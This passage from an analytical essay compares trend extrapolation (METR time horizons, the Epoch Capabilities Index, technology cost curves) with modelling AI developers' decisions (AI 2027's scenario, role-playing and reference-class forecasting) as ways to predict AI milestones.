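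METR published its replacement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where judgement mattered. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

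### AI 2027's story and its timeline model

AI 2027 follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain, whose AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story draws on trends, feedback and tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments and decide what each will do next. This makes it a developer model. As in Allison's account of bargaining, the players can reach an outcome that none of them wanted. But the players know little more than other outsiders about how real companies make decisions.

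None of AI 2027's writers thought 2027 was the median date, though they considered it plausible. They had mostly finished the story before METR published its time-horizon trend, so the timeline model was more a check on the story than its source.

The model estimated when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months. The forecasters chose different horizons for a superhuman coder to reach, ten years for Eli Lifland and six weeks for Nikola Jurkovic. Each gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about the same to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The model then shortened the estimated time to account for AI speeding up AI research.

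### How automated research speeds up the trend

The story and the model in AI 2027 both rely on this last step. In the story, OpenBrain uses its best AI to do research that produces a better AI, then uses the better AI to do more research. In the model, the same process makes the time horizon grow faster.

Suppose a share *s* of progress comes from research and the rest from more computing power, and that AI makes research *m* times as fast. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

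(1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*.

If research accounts for 60% of progress and AI doubles the speed of research, progress becomes 1.6 times as fast, and a doubling time of four months falls to two and a half. These numbers are illustrative. The real gain may be smaller, because researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The company decides how many chips they get and whether to use its best model for research before releasing it.

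Changes in how the AI Futures Project models research automation have moved its forecast dates more than any new data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The group attributed most of the change to better modelling of research automation, including smaller gains before coding is fully automated. The new model also tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and the group says many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses.

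In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland again moved their median dates for an automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The term now meant an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers. Both forecasters now thought METR's time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6 and made a judgement call to cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. This removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at his new rate.

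### titotal's critique and Lifland's reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the original timeline model, aimed mainly at the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. This is why the starting point hardly matters, as the table shows. The table uses a working month of 167 hours and leaves out research automation.

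| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would be useless, yet on the accelerating curve it reaches a ten-year horizon only eight months later than one that starts at 15 minutes. titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but thought AI 2027 needed much stronger reasons for choosing it. AI 2027 allowed for no uncertainty in the 10% figure or the 15-minute starting point.

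titotal also found that one of their arguments pointed the wrong way. The authors had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as support for an accelerating trend. But shorter delays make public progress look faster than the progress inside companies, so the true trend would probably be slower.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed to remove the argument about delays, admitted that a graph they had shared misrepresented the model, and awarded titotal $500. He defended the rest, arguing that a forecaster has to estimate important effects even without data, and that leaving out research automation would itself be a strong assumption. He called the model the least bad one available, and said that even without the accelerating curve it gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

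Leaving automated research out of a model amounts to assuming it will have no effect, which is hard to defend. But when a model has many guessed settings, its results mostly reflect its builders' opinions, and titotal was right that its technical appearance could hide this. Lifland at first expected the critique to leave his median roughly unchanged, then added that it might move significantly. Six months later, the group's new model shifted his median by years.

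A year of data couldn't have settled whether the time horizon was doubling steadily or accelerating, so the forecast depends on which curve the forecaster already believes in. After 12 months, steady doubling takes the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 95, and the accelerating curve takes it to 115. METR's measurement errors are much larger than that difference. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, which is well above both predictions but could also result from steady doubling every three months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches the same conclusion after fitting four curves to METR's data, including one that accelerates and one that levels off.

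### Hilton's objection to faster-than-exponential fits

Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to give even 5% probability to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's data. He leaves aside the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, so someone could accept his objection and still expect AI to accelerate progress.

A forecaster from the AI Futures side largely agreed with him about the data but still defended the faster curve. The forecaster argued that people who can manage a one-year project have general skills that also let them manage a two-year one, so if AI systems acquire the same skills, extending them to longer tasks should get easier. Hilton did not accept that such skills let people handle projects of any length. titotal had a related doubt, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

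Another argument is that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so the time horizon must eventually become infinite. Whether this follows depends on how the horizon is defined. METR defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, so an AI could outperform every person at ten-year projects and still have a 50% horizon of less than ten years, because it fails at most of them.

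According to METR's note, changing only how fast the doublings speed up in the AI Futures model moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later revised upwards, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028. That fits Kokotajlo's statement that the automated coder would arrive in 2028 at that pace. Because progress in the scenario accelerates, real progress would also have to accelerate to stay at 65%.

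The story's good grades on qualitative predictions are weak evidence for developer modelling, because loose wording makes such predictions easy to get right. For example, the story described the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable, which would fit almost any agent of that year. The authors also chose which statements to grade and decided whether each was on pace.

Suppose a typical qualitative prediction had a 90% chance of coming true if the story's account of AI companies was right, and an 80% chance if it was wrong. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Ten successes would multiply the odds in favour of the story's account by a little over three, even if they were independent, which they are not.

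Many of the easier predictions also needed no tabletop exercise. Assuming that companies would carry on as before was enough to predict that they would buy more chips and sell more agents. A harder test would be whether the exercises predicted the training pauses and the cancelled release of 2026 better than that assumption did. Progress was faster than the seven-month trend implied but slower than in the scenario, so neither method was clearly more accurate.

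Naam graded the scenario much more harshly, using figures from inside two companies. AI had an 80% success rate on researchers' real tasks that were about nine minutes long at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He estimates that time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times too long, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario more than 100 times too long.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure. Naam acknowledges that an expert may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would reduce the gap for the benchmark projections to a factor of three or four. Researchers may also give better models harder and vaguer work, so success rates could stay flat while the models improve. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world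 horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied, which is a more serious problem for the scenario. Four months is a short period, but the finding is based on the work that AI would have to automate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less likely to run out of hard tasks, because it combines many benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The increase is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14.

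Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which agrees well with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the rule comes from METR's own results. Developers also train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, which could raise both the index and the horizon without an equal gain in useful ability.

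If automated research had doubled the pace of progress across the industry, the index should have risen by nearly 30 points a year. But METR found such an acceleration inside Anthropic, where it examined internal data and interviewed staff from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, so without it progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast.

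In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about AI improving itself, Zvi described this as several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. It would also be the strongest evidence so far for the process that drives the scenario. However, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

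The two findings can both be true. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR's data included three internal models better than any available to the public. Epoch AI can't score those until Anthropic releases them. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up, which a company can do without raising the industry's best score. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

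If AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic and the company releases the resulting models, the Epoch index should climb well above its trend in 2027. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, the index should keep rising by about 14 points a year.

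## How the two methods have scored across many forecasts

AI 2027 is a single scenario, and the people who wrote it also graded it. Checking hundreds or thousands of old forecasts is a better test of a method, because luck in any one case matters less. Most studies of this kind cover forecasts based on trends. There is less research on predicting decisions, and it covers pay disputes and railways rather than AI companies.

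### Trends against expert opinion

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecast's method and how far ahead it looked made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The work grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents for the project's 2012 report and managed to check 1,055 of them.

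Experts had one advantage, in that the events they predicted had happened more often than those predicted by other methods, though not always on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. The experts' strength would suit AI milestones, since experts often know which projects have funding. But the experts may have chosen safer events. If they predicted things that had an 80% chance of eventually happening, and the trend forecasters predicted things with a 50% chance, the experts would lead by 30 percentage points without knowing anything extra.

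The forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early, whereas driverless-car companies, which had something to sell, always promised dates that were too early.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 called very likely. Fewer than half arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computing and communication did. Costs in those fields kept falling and performance kept improving for decades, so a prediction of almost any sensible application had a good chance of coming true.

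Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know whether forecasts of ten years or more could be trusted. He commissioned a follow-up from the same research team, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which set out to check at least 400 of them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from this study or the earlier one. Few of the old forecasts came with a probability, so a scorer cannot tell a confident mistake from a hedged one. There was usually no simple baseline forecast of the same event, such as a straight-line extrapolation, so it is unclear how difficult the questions were. He also found the two studies' model of random guessing unconvincing.

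His most serious objection is that quantitative forecasters may have done better partly because they were working on more predictable subjects. Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, and people tend to extrapolate when they have good data.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) avoids several of these problems. His experts gave probabilities for fixed sets of answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Tetlock compared their forecasts with random guessing and simple rules on the same questions, and found no subject in which the experts clearly beat crude extrapolation. The questions were about politics and economics, mostly no more than five years ahead. The results are good evidence that a trend beats an expert's unaided opinion, but Tetlock did not test an explicit model of what an organisation will do.

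### How error grows with the horizon

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) measured how quickly trend forecasts go wrong, using the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecast with what happened. Errors grew with the length of the forecast at a fairly regular rate.

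Using data up to 2009, they predicted that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error they expected was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and more than a factor of five after 21.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth with a model called a random walk with drift. An ordinary trend line treats an unusually good year as a temporary departure and expects the next year to return to the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever this one ended:

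*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *μ* + *n*(*t* + 1).

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. To forecast *τ* years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds *τ* average changes. If the average comes from *m* past changes, the expected squared error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term grows because every year adds a shock and the old shocks never fade. The second grows faster because a forecaster who has misjudged the average change repeats the mistake every year. When the average is estimated from five past changes, the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, and beyond that the second is larger.

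Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each hindcast used only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good or bad years tended to be followed by similar ones. After they adjusted the model for this, it matched the data well. At the longest horizons, real progress was slightly slower than forecast.

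They then applied the model to solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year and was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The table uses their formula and estimates, with prices in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

Even with data on 33 yearly changes, the model gives about a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

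The error in a milestone's forecast date is roughly the error in the forecast level divided by the yearly progress. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also improve less steadily. For the fastest ones, the improvement in a given year typically differs from the yearly average by about 0.8 times that average. If an AI measure behaves the same way, has six years of data and is three years from a milestone on its current trend, their formula gives the date a standard error of about two years. This is only a rough guide because their data are costs rather than test scores, but a forecaster who gives a date three years away to the nearest month is claiming far more precision than these technologies would justify.

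### Does progress follow time or effort?

Two of the formulas that Nagy and colleagues tested reflect different views of what drives progress. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Nagy and colleagues treat total production as a stand-in for accumulated effort, so Wright's law is a kind of effort-adjusted trend.

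Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind because production in nearly all these industries also grew exponentially. If cost falls over time as e^(−*mt*), which is Moore's law, and total production *x* grows as e^(*gt*), then cost is proportional to *x*^(−*m*/*g*), which is Wright's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose that solar costs fall 10% a year while total production doubles every three years, so that each doubling cuts the cost by about 27%. If production started doubling every 18 months, Wright's law would predict costs falling almost twice as fast, while Moore's law would still predict 10% a year. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such changes to say which law would be right.

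Extrapolation's good record comes mainly from industries where effort grew steadily, so a model of the developers would have added little. For AI milestones, the most important gap in the research on trends is how well extrapolation works when effort changes suddenly, as it did when DeepMind started working on Go and when training compute paused after AlphaGo Zero.

Hindcasts also overstate the small advantage of Wright's law. The law predicts the cost at a given level of production, and in a hindcast the researcher already knows how much the industry went on to produce. A real forecaster has to predict that as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) developed error ranges for Wright's law forecasts too, but using them still requires an estimate of future production.

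Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth in solar production and found that solar could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The extrapolation was much too fast, while the agency's scenario now looks too slow. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, and they gave no error range for their production forecast.

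### Trends that are missing from the data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement over the whole record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which 13 to leave out.

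Other technologies never entered the data. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production. A product abandoned after four years would not have qualified, however impressive its early progress. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted. If one trend in five stops early, and the others reach a target on time in 60% of cases, the true success rate is 48%, but counting only the survivors gives 60%.

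Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time leaving out a random half of their technologies, and the results hardly changed. This rules out a few odd cases as the source of the result, but it can't show the effect of technologies missing from the original data.

AI also has the opposite problem, because a measure can stop being useful early when systems do too well on it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Few would last long enough to qualify for a study like these.

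### Predicting decisions by role-playing

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, ran the best-known tests of methods for predicting decisions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and artists' occupation of a museum. He disguised the conflicts so participants would not recognise them, and asked which of several decisions the parties had made.

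One group used unaided judgement. The second was made up of 21 game theorists, who study how rational parties choose when the result depends on what others do. In the third, people role-played the two sides and negotiated, and Green used their decision as the forecast.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 158 | 64% |

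Unaided judgement did about as well as picking an answer at random. Green argues that each side's choice depends on the other's reactions, and nobody can work through several rounds of these reactions in their head. Role-players don't have to, because the reactions happen in front of them. In a 2005 follow-up with more conflicts, role-playing kept its large lead, while the game theorists lost most of theirs. This result is discouraging for forecasters who infer a company's plans from its incentives alone, as in Allison's first account.

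The weak point is the choice of cases. The 464 forecasts cover only six conflicts, which Green did not choose at random. Conflicts with surprising results make more interesting cases, and a set of them would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. With only six conflicts, a given method would also come out ahead in at least five about 11% of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

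The results may not apply to AI companies either. Green's participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, and the descriptions they were given covered most of what the two sides knew. Someone playing the head of an AI laboratory has to decide budgets and dates over several years without seeing the laboratory's test results. AI 2027 drew on exercises of this harder kind.

### Correcting plans with past projects

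Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has the strongest evidence about how organisations' own plans go wrong. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten went over budget. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

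The estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that planners making honest mistakes would have learned from them, and that many had kept their estimates low to get projects approved. Companies that announce early dates for AI systems can have a similar motive.

His remedy, reference class forecasting, uses the overruns of similar past projects instead of the details of the plan. The forecaster adds enough to the estimate to cover a chosen share of those overruns. Under British government guidance from 2004, a railway needed an extra 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg described an early use on a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost of £255 million. The corrections raised that to £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

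Edinburgh eventually opened a tram line in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The route had changed from the original plan, so this is not a fair test of the corrected figures, but the correction was in the right direction. Flyvbjerg's evidence that plans are too optimistic is much stronger than the evidence that corrected plans are accurate. The correction also works only if the new project resembles the old ones. Builders have finished thousands of roads and railways, whereas an AI laboratory's promise of an automated researcher has hardly any precedents.

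Forecasting from reference classes has something in common with both methods. It concerns what organisations do, but it extends a pattern in past results and needs no theory of anyone's motives. Flyvbjerg's results therefore support keeping statistics on developers' promises, but they do not show that anyone can work out what a particular developer is thinking.

### The record on AI

Older AI forecasts were mostly opinions. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when machines would reach human-level intelligence, some from the 1950s. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. The forecasters disagreed, but most of their dates had not yet arrived, so the review could not show which of them were right.

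In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with the results on the olympiad question and three AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Over all the short-term questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters made large errors about AI despite their good general record.

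A simple extrapolation would have done better on at least one of those benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022, four months before the tournament closed. An S-shaped curve through those two points, levelling off at 100%, reaches about 98% by June 2024. The real figure by then was above 80%, so the curve was too high, but it pointed to the rapid progress that most forecasters thought unlikely. This example uses only one benchmark and two data points, and it is easy to choose a suitable curve when the result is known. A straight line through the flat stretch of training costs before 2022 would have missed the growth in spending that followed.

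Sarma and colleagues complain that AI forecasting has too few forecasts with known results to show whose probabilities can be trusted, and that its most influential models get too little independent checking. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of experts in 2020 what the field should work on, checking forecasts against results was already among the highest priorities. The panel thought statistical methods were more promising than judgement, which it saw as a useful supplement. But only 12 people rated the options, and they gave opinions about the methods without testing them.

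### Scoring both methods on the same questions

These results can't be used to rank the two methods because they are scored differently. A forecast of the price of solar power can be off by a factor of two, whereas a forecast in Green's conflicts was simply right or wrong. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasting exercises rarely test different methods on the same questions. When researchers do compare methods, the one that does worse is usually unaided opinion, which is easy to beat by extrapolating a trend and was also easy to beat by role-playing.

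A fair test of the two methods on AI would have one team extrapolate trends and another predict what each developer would attempt, fund and release. Both would give probabilities for the same milestones before any results were known. Some of the milestones would have to be ones that no laboratory was yet pursuing, because the teams should disagree most about those. The test would also need many milestones. If one method were right 60% of the time and the other 50%, each would need nearly 400 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. AI milestones are far from independent, since one good model can reach a dozen in the same month.
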